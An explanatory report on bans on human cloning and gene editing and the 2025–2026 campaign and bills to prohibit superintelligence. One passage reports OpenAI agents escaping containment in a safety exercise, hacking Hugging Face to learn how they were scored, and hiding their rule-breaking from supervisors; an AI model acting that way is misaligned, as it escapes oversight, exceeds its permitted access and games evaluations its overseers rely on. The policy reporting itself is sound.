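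Canada's definition could also prohibit too much. Scientists hope to grow both eggs and sperm from reprogrammed cells. If they combined an egg and a sperm made from one person's cells, all of the embryo's chromosomes would come from that person. But the child would not be a copy, because the genes would have been reshuffled, as they are in any egg or sperm.

Bernard Lo and his colleagues proposed wording that avoids both problems, according to Biopolitical Times. It would prohibit placing in any womb, human or animal, an entity that could develop into a complete organism and is nearly genetically identical to a living or dead person. This describes the result most people objected to, but it would not satisfy religious conservatives because it leaves research cloning legal.

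Even this wording requires a court to decide what could develop into a complete organism. According to *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* (McKay, 2026), researchers can now grow stem cells into clusters that behave for several days much like an embryo implanting in the womb, and no American law determines when such a cluster counts as an embryo. In South Africa, lawyers disagree about whether the clause banning reproductive cloning also bans editing an embryo's genes.

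### Why there is no cloned child

If laws were the main obstacle, we would expect someone to have cloned a child where no law applied. More than half the American states had no cloning law in 2015. The FDA claimed authority over cloning nationwide, so the United States was not entirely unregulated, but Zavos and Clonaid both went abroad. The bans may have deterred skilled doctors who never announced an interest in cloning, though this effect is impossible to measure. The known attempts also had problems other than the law.

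#### Failure and danger

Monkey cloning is the best guide to a human attempt. In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly. They used more than 400 eggs, according to GeekWire, and only two clones, both made from fetal cells, survived. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) gives the figures for these two. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports the later cloning of a young adult. Rhesus macaques were harder to clone. Mitalipov's team in Oregon had failed in 2010, and *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* describes a success in Shanghai only after the researchers changed the method.

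| Announced | Species and source of the nuclei | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Rhesus macaque | 67 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | Long-tailed macaque, fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018 | Long-tailed macaque, adult cells | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | Long-tailed macaque, young adult's cells | 325 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| 2024 | Rhesus macaque, usual method | 484 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
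| 2024 | Rhesus macaque, changed method | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

At the 2019 rate, a clinic would need 65 embryos and 13 women for each baby, and more than two-thirds of the pregnancies would fail. Zavos transferred 11 embryos. Even if each had been as likely to produce a live birth as the Shanghai team's embryos in 2018 or 2019, he would have had at least a 75 per cent chance of no baby. His chance of success was probably lower still, because the Shanghai team treated its embryos with substances that help to reset the nucleus, a method it developed years after his attempts.

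A cloned child would still be at risk after birth. The New Atlantis cites a survey of cloning studies in which a median of 44 per cent of cloned cattle had defects, including kidney and heart disorders, although the figure for mice and pigs was typically 10 per cent or less. Doctors could not tell parents whether the risk to their child would be closer to that for cattle or to that for mice and pigs.

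This explains the failures before 2018 very well, but the later ones less well. All five monkeys born in 2019 were doing well, at up to 141 days old, when the researchers published their results. The rhesus male born by the modified method had lived for more than two years. For that method, the researchers put the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which form the body, inside the outer layer of an ordinary fertilised embryo, so that the placenta developed from normal cells. They began with 113 cloned embryos to get the 11 they transferred. A rich and reckless clinic might now succeed with a human if it could find enough eggs and willing women, but no competent laboratory has announced that it wants to try.

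#### Demand and alternatives

People selling cloning said that demand was high. Boisselier called it "huge". A newspaper in the United Arab Emirates reported that 5,000 couples had joined Antinori's programme, according to DW's *First Cloned Baby on the Way?* (2002). In 2009, Zavos gave a lower and more believable figure of just over 100 serious enquiries. He charged between $45,000 and $75,000. By then, fertility clinics around the world were treating hundreds of thousands of patients a year.

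Most people who might consider cloning have a better choice. The New Atlantis gives the example of a couple who both carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder. Cloning either parent would guarantee a child without the disease, but so would using sperm or eggs from a genetically tested donor. The couple could also test their own embryos and choose a healthy one, which would give them a child related to both of them. Only a few groups would get something from cloning that they couldn't get another way, such as people who produce no eggs or sperm and insist on a genetic child, or bereaved parents like Hunt who want a copy of a child who died, though the copy would be a different person.

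#### Professional norms, journals and funding

Scientists and doctors tried to isolate the people who promised clones. An association of private fertility clinics expelled Antinori, and its president said that scientists would believe in the pregnancy he claimed only if a reputable journal published the work (Times Higher Education). An editor at Nature, which had published the Dolly paper, said the journal ignored Clonaid because it did not consider the announcement scientifically valid (PBS 2003). In 2004 fertility scientists asked the British media not to give Zavos publicity unless he produced evidence.

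None of this stopped Antinori or Zavos, who already had their own clinics and wanted publicity more than professional approval. But it probably kept skilled people from working with them. Cloning requires removing the nucleus from an egg without destroying the egg, and anyone who could do this could work in a legitimate laboratory and had a career to lose, so most of the people willing to clone a child lacked the skill to do it.

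American funding rules had less effect. The FDA's *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification* describes a bar on federal money for human nuclear transfer, but the bar did not apply to monkeys. According to The New Atlantis, the National Institutes of Health awarded more than three dozen grants for cloning-related research on non-human primates between 1991 and 2004, and Mitalipov's work with monkeys was the foundation for his work with human embryos.

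#### The Oregon stem cells

When Mitalipov's team made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, about one in five of the embryos became blastocysts, compared with roughly half of embryos made by ordinary IVF. A team that did the same in 2014 expected about one egg in ten to produce a blastocyst. Women's health advocates still objected to paying for eggs, and religious conservatives to destroying embryos, but neither group could stop research that Oregon and Congress had never outlawed.

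Oregon had not outlawed reproductive cloning either, but the team did not try to make a child. It had a respectable purpose for the stem cells, a journal willing to publish the work and private money to pay for it, and would have had none of these for a cloned child. This suggests that the wishes of skilled people mattered more than state law. Federal law may also have had an effect, because the FDA claimed authority over anyone who placed a cloned embryo in a womb.

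### The gene-edited twins in China

The case of He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, shows how quickly a norm can fail when the forbidden procedure is easier than cloning. In 2015 an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to edit genes that children would pass on to their descendants. In November 2018 He Jiankui reported that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and tried to alter a gene so that the children would resist infection. Because he used embryos made by ordinary IVF, his patients had a reasonable chance of pregnancy, and he did not need the hundreds of eggs or dozens of surrogates that cloning might require.

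In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because China had guidelines against implanting gene-edited embryos but no specific crime. An amendment to the criminal code made it an offence from March 2021 to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo.

The punishment probably discouraged imitators, but it came after the births. Scientists at the Francis Crick Institute in London and the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm still edit human embryos, but do not let any of them develop past fourteen days or use them to start a pregnancy, according to *Human Germline Editing* (2023). Gene editing was restrained by much the same mixture of guidelines, disapproval and scattered laws as cloning, and one determined scientist got around them. This is the best evidence that the difficulty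 of cloning has helped the ban on it hold. If cloning a person had been as easy as editing an IVF embryo, someone like He would probably have done it.

### Why cloning drew more bans than gene editing

Kerry Macintosh, an American law professor, has compared the two technologies but is not neutral. In *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium*, Macintosh opposed the moratorium that scientists and ethicists proposed after He's announcement, arguing that it could become permanent, slow useful research and stigmatise children born with modified genes.

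In 2024 Macintosh gave two main reasons why cloning attracted so many bans. First, cloning is asexual, and people wrongly saw it as copying a person. Gene editing seems closer to ordinary reproduction because it changes an embryo that already has two genetic parents. Second, cloning was associated with research that destroyed embryos for their stem cells. Gene editing mostly avoided this association because, by the time it became practical, scientists could make and edit stem cells without creating embryos. Macintosh therefore expects fierce opposition to any future technique that destroys many embryos, such as growing eggs and sperm from body cells so that a couple can choose among hundreds of embryos.

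The second reason fits the behaviour of religious conservatives, who cared more about the embryos than about the copying. But in Congress, cloning's entanglement with abortion made it an urgent issue for anti-abortion groups and also made a law against it impossible to pass. Macintosh's account better explains why legislators introduced so many cloning bills than which of them became law.

Congress did restrict gene editing. Since 2015 it has added a clause to the FDA's annual budget that bars the agency from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. Macintosh thinks this is partly why nobody has needed to pass a ban. The clause is stronger than the agency's position on cloning, which the agency could change if someone proved that cloning was safe. It also didn't need its own Senate vote, which the cloning bills never got, because it was a small part of a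 bill that had to pass to keep the government running. But it lapses unless Congress renews it each year.

Macintosh predicts that legislators would not respond with a ban if Congress relaxed the clause to allow the correction of serious genetic diseases, but that they might keep the clause to avoid a debate about enhancement. Japan's parliament did take up enhancement, passing a law in July 2026 to prevent the birth of "designer babies" with traits chosen by their parents (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). It acted against gene editing even though the technology did not resemble copying and was not part of a dispute about stem cells.

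## The alliance to prohibit superintelligence, 2025–2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the work has "strong public buy-in". An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and lists the dangers people fear from it, which range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction.

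More than 71,000 people have signed the open letter, about 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the best-known signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two evangelical leaders, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore, also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

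The signatories did not specify how either condition would be met, including which scientists must agree and whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in Congress would prove public support. This vagueness made the statement easier to sign, because people who expected the prohibition to be temporary could join people who wanted it to be permanent. Bengio, for example, wrote about what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while Moore called building it immoral and "completely unnecessary".

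Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. As legislation, it would be a moratorium, because companies could not develop superintelligence until the conditions were met. But Russell was right that it mainly shifts the burden of proof. Companies would have to show that superintelligence was safe before building it, whereas now a government that wants to stop them has to show that it is dangerous.

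### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

From 26 to 28 January 2026, the Future of Life Institute hosted about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans without telling them beforehand who else was coming. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives, and organisers who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president were in the same room as pro-Trump commentators, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The participants' principles appeared on 4 March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Future of Life Institute wrote the preamble itself, as its *Keep The Future Human* (2026) acknowledges.

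The published text has 33 principles, which is also the institute's count, though AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34. The five headings cover human control of AI, monopoly power, the protection of childhood and relationships, personal liberty, and the legal responsibility of AI companies. One principle repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence, with the same two conditions for lifting the ban. Another forbids designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and sets no conditions for lifting that ban.

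Most of the other principles are about AI that people already use. The signatories want chatbots tested for their effect on suicidal thoughts before release, and AI-generated content labeled if it could pass for human work. They oppose legal personhood for AI and bailouts for AI companies. They also want criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophe or illegally target children.

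Bannon, Beck, Rice, Kim and Moore signed again. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) also names Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate. The supporting organisations included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The New Atlantis, the journal that had opposed human cloning, is also on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now gives totals of 908 individuals, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and 313 organisations. The total for organisations is less impressive than the best-known names suggest, because many are tiny firms and several are listed more than once.

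Signatories did not have to endorse every principle, since in the New Orleans text published by the Future of Life Institute they only "agree with the spirit" of the principles. Project Liberty Institute, which Hardin listed among the leading supporters, added a note that some of the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, supported the "spirit" of the Declaration and attached its own statement, which called for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection, a say for workers in AI research, and five other policies, none of which mentions superintelligence.

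The Future of Life Institute also ran an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, which had a budget of up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

### Each camp's reasons

The AI researchers feared losing control. Bengio argued that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years, and that scientists did not yet know how to design systems that cannot harm people, whether through the systems' own goals or through malicious use. He also wanted the public to have a much stronger say. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House security official, applied the same reasoning to weapons, arguing that nobody should release a technology as lethal as humanity until its makers know that it cannot escape human control.

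The religious conservatives worried more about what AI might do to the human person. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanists want to use technology to alter or surpass human nature, and the Declaration's preamble attacks an "influential fringe" that holds this view. Toscano said AI should serve the family, the worker and the common good. Kim, who was more moderate, wanted "clear and morally informed parameters" and thought AI could do much to relieve suffering.

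The unions were concerned about work. The AFL-CIO's institute called work "an essential element of human dignity" and warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to promise to "make safety as important as innovation". She cited as a model her union's agreement with Microsoft to protect students' data, an approach that requires no ban.

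Parents who blamed chatbots for harming their children had the most immediate grievance. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after interacting with a chatbot, told *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) that she was campaigning for laws to protect children from social media and AI. She said that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety.

The Declaration's phrase "race to replace" connects these fears. It can refer to a machine replacing a worker, a chatbot replacing a friend or a superintelligence replacing human government, and the same companies are responsible in every case. But only the first group of reasons leads directly to a prohibition on superintelligence. Garcia and the unions agreed to the prohibition but needed it less than Bengio did. A strict law on chatbots would achieve much of what Garcia wanted, and better labour law much of what the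 unions wanted, even if companies kept trying to build superintelligence.

### What the polls asked

The condition of public buy-in gave the institute a reason to commission polls. Alongside the Statement, it released a national survey in which 64 per cent said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the present state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support this, because the 95 per cent who did not support unregulated development may include people who want rules rather than a prohibition and people with no opinion. The figure for the question about superintelligence was 64 per cent.

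The second survey, published with the Declaration, sampled 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69 per cent agreed with a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until the Statement's two conditions were met, 9 per cent disagreed, and the rest took neither side. The wording makes it easy to agree, since anyone who disagrees must favour building superintelligence before scientists think it is safe or before the public wants it.

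The institute also asked people to choose between two visions of AI. In one, humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, and companies are held responsible for harm. In the other, progress is fast, the government avoids heavy rules and markets decide. Respondents preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10, including 89 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 per cent of Trump's. The published summary includes no question about what people would give up for a prohibition, such as faster medical research or a lead over China, the losses that opponents emphasise.

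Independent polls found similar unease but, unlike the institute's own surveys, did not ask about a prohibition. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI and that 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 53 per cent were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier.

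### The Pro-Human Assembly

Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was the first to take the demand to Congress. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction of new AI data centres (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The draft bill's findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence and credit it to Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", without mentioning the conservatives or clergy who also signed (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). Bannon also opposed the data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

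The campaign gained an example that July, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported they were looking for answers to their assignment. METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated, concluded they were mainly trying to learn how the exercise was scored. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, and tried to hide it. Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

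On 15 September the institute held a day-long conference in Washington, the Pro-Human Assembly. Curi's advance report listed speakers from across politics, including Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus; Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican; Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over fears about safety; and Kim, Weingarten and Garcia.

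Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie", according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). He also called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders's summary of the risks. He said the two had "a quite different opinion of the president" but had to rise above partisanship.

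Sanders and Bannon agreed most about the companies. Sanders complained that a handful of the richest people in the world had made nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon accused the same people of wanting to keep the profits while the public bore the risks, including the cost of any bailouts.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about who should act and about China. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law. Bannon thought legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while" and preferred that Trump take executive action (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Executive action was faster but depended entirely on Trump, who had dismissed the existential fears as "a hoax" the day before. On China, Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning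 to regulation at home. Cutting off chips might slow China down, but it would make a treaty harder to negotiate.

Other members of Congress who worried about AI had their own bills. Blackburn's bill, described in *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* (Office of Senator Blackburn), aims to promote innovation while protecting children, creators and communities and stopping censorship. On the day of the Assembly, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). According to the text on congress.wiki, a bill that Hawley introduced in 2025 would have the government test advanced AI and propose ways of "preventing or managing" superintelligence, including nationalisation, but would not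 prohibit superintelligence.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. In between, Sanders arranged a briefing for senators with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Common Dreams.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first definition is much wider than the one in the Statement, whose signatories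 opposed AI that outperforms everyone at essentially everything. The Associated Press, which saw the bill before its release, described it as covering systems that exceed human ability and did not mention those that only match it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

The ban would have no end date and no conditions for lifting it. It would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill lists six such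 traits and that any one makes a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

Developers of advanced AI would have to stop work until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. They would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting development and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor the most capable systems throughout their existence and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

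Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means being forced to dissolve. The department would also have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence, and American policy would include export controls to stop others from building it.

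Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Reason argued that it would still outlaw the leading companies' current models. The sponsors had said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations, so an executive who meant no harm could still face them.

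This criticism is hard to answer from the wording that Reason quotes. The sponsors' plan to have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests that they expected companies to alter existing models and keep using them. But a model's programming skill also lets it speed up AI research, and a company may not be able to remove that ability without removing the skill. If the ban on precursors worked as Reason describes, it would also outlast the temporary pause, so the main laboratories could not resume even after the department had written all its rules.

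### Who endorsed the bill and who held back

The bill came only from the left. Sanders votes with the Democrats and Casar leads the House progressives. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, and that people should not take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said he thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

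Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but "a more measured approach is necessary". He and his organisation had signed the Declaration, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence. Three weeks before the bill appeared, he wrote a newspaper article urging Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat from California, responded to the bill's release by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is also much less than a ban.

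Steinhauser and Bannon had not necessarily changed their minds. They had endorsed a prohibition that would end when scientists and the public were satisfied. The bill's prohibition had no such condition, and the bill added a pause on other advanced AI, a new government department and long prison terms. A week before he could read the bill, Bannon had said he preferred executive action. A conservative who wanted to stop superintelligence could reasonably object to giving a federal department the power to approve every advanced system. The sponsors could reply that somebody has to enforce a prohibition, and that the Declaration calls for independent oversight with authority to prohibit.

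### The president, the House speaker and China

In September Trump called fears of an existential threat from AI a hoax and ruled out new federal limits, arguing that AI was important to the economy and that the United States had to keep its lead over China. He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would rename AI "superintelligence", the campaigners' word for the danger, because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

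Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was less dismissive. He said that lawmakers would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, though it would take time to write a bill with enough support. But "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," he said on the day of the Assembly. "We will lose the race."

Johnson argues that a U.S. law binds only Americans. If China continued while American companies stopped, the United States would give up its lead and the world might still get superintelligence, built by a government that Americans trust even less than their own companies. Sanders, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union, and urged Trump to use Xi's visit to Washington that week to agree on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. The bill would also use export controls against countries that did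 not cooperate.

These are plans for reaching an agreement, but the bill would stop American companies before there was one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to this. He replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against trusting the companies, but it does not address what China would do.

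The signatories' answer to the argument about a race is that nobody would win it. The Future of Life Institute summarises *Control Inversion*, a study by its co-founder Anthony Aguirre, as showing why superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, the first country to build superintelligence would only lose control sooner than its rival, so both have a reason to stop. If superintelligence would obey its makers, Trump is right that being first matters enormously, and a one-sided ban would be dangerous. The dispute over China is therefore partly about whether anyone can control the technology. But even if Aguirre is right, the Chinese government may not agree with him, and a one-sided American ban would rely on persuading it.

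### The companies' own proposals

Some leaders of AI companies had been asking for a slowdown before Sanders's bill, and his office collected their remarks in March. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms.

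The companies had also made promises that did not depend on what their rivals did. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes Meta's commitment to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely and the companies lacked safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its precautions. Sanders's office said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour these promises, and presented the bill as a way to make them do so.

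Over the weekend before the Assembly, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay promising to rein in work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. He cited AI's growing ability to improve itself and the break-in at Hugging Face. He asked governments to require transparency from developers and encourage outside audits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, both bitter rivals of Anthropic, quickly endorsed the essay. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on the day Sanders released his bill, technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act.

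Sanders called the pledges "a start, but it's not enough", and compared them with easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. Bannon was more suspicious and accused the executives of turning a crisis to their advantage. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who was about to leave the House, later objected that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. The companies had an interest in rules they could tolerate. But their statements also undermined Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, because the people describing it stood to profit most from AI.

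On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

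Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

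| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Developing superintelligence | On the same two conditions |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Designing AI to copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown | No end stated |
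| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor characteristic | No end stated |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Developing advanced AI | When the new department has written its rules |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Passing each agreed limit on ability | When a company shows that it has adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's proposal resembles the Statement's demand that developers prove safety first, but it does not require public support. Under the Statement, even a company with perfect safeguards would have to wait until people wanted superintelligence. The institute's supporters had complained from the start that nobody building these systems had asked humanity's permission.

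### After the midterm elections

The bill had little chance in the Congress where Sanders introduced it. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the House left Washington in mid-September until after the November elections. But Democrats won majorities in both chambers in those elections, starting in January 2027. Sanders said AI had been a major campaign issue across the country, called it a national emergency, and again asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Trump remained in office, so a bill would still need his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

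Some Democrats supported part of Sanders's plan. Elissa Slotkin, a senator from Michigan, called for a pause on advanced AI, according to Newsweek. She also proposed a bipartisan committee of both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

Others wanted something milder. Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia joined Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Unlike the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill, the caucus's founders came from both parties. Whitesides complained that debates in Washington offered a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. This misdescribes the bill, which would leave much of AI legal, but it shows how easily opponents can present a ban on superintelligence as a ban on AI.

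Amodei expected intense activity on AI legislation in the following months. He said he could accept a verifiable pause that was "truly global" and included China, but thought it unlikely. In the meantime he wanted democracies to regulate the pace of development while restricting chip exports, tightening security at laboratories and cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He hoped to slow China enough that democracies could slow down too. His position combined Sanders's demand for regulation with Bannon's demand to cut off Chinese access to American technology, but it fell well short of a prohibition.

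Some campaigners went to court instead. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs relied on California's law against unfair business practices and quoted the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity. A judge could order a halt without a vote in Congress or the president's agreement. But the plaintiffs were using a law about business conduct to seek a halt that no legislature had imposed.

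In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason connects this proposal with METR's newly published estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Casar thought such a bill might attract some Republicans. He said the restriction would last "until we have better control on the situation", which is closer to what Bannon and Steinhauser had signed than to the permanent ban he had introduced in September. Asked how the new bill would work, he referred to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

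## How far the cloning experience applies to superintelligence

Campaigners cited human cloning as a precedent more than two years before they demanded a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said society had "hit pause" on dangerous technologies before, and a footnote listed human cloning as the first example. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gave a different precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

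Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, has used the cloning example most. In a radio interview for The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he asked the host to imagine how much money someone could make from a million improved copies of him. Tegmark said that people found the idea disgusting, so cloning became stigmatised and eventually illegal, and that nobody meets clones in the street. He told Glenn Beck's conservative audience that cloning "became so stigmatized it just didn't happen", according to Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025).

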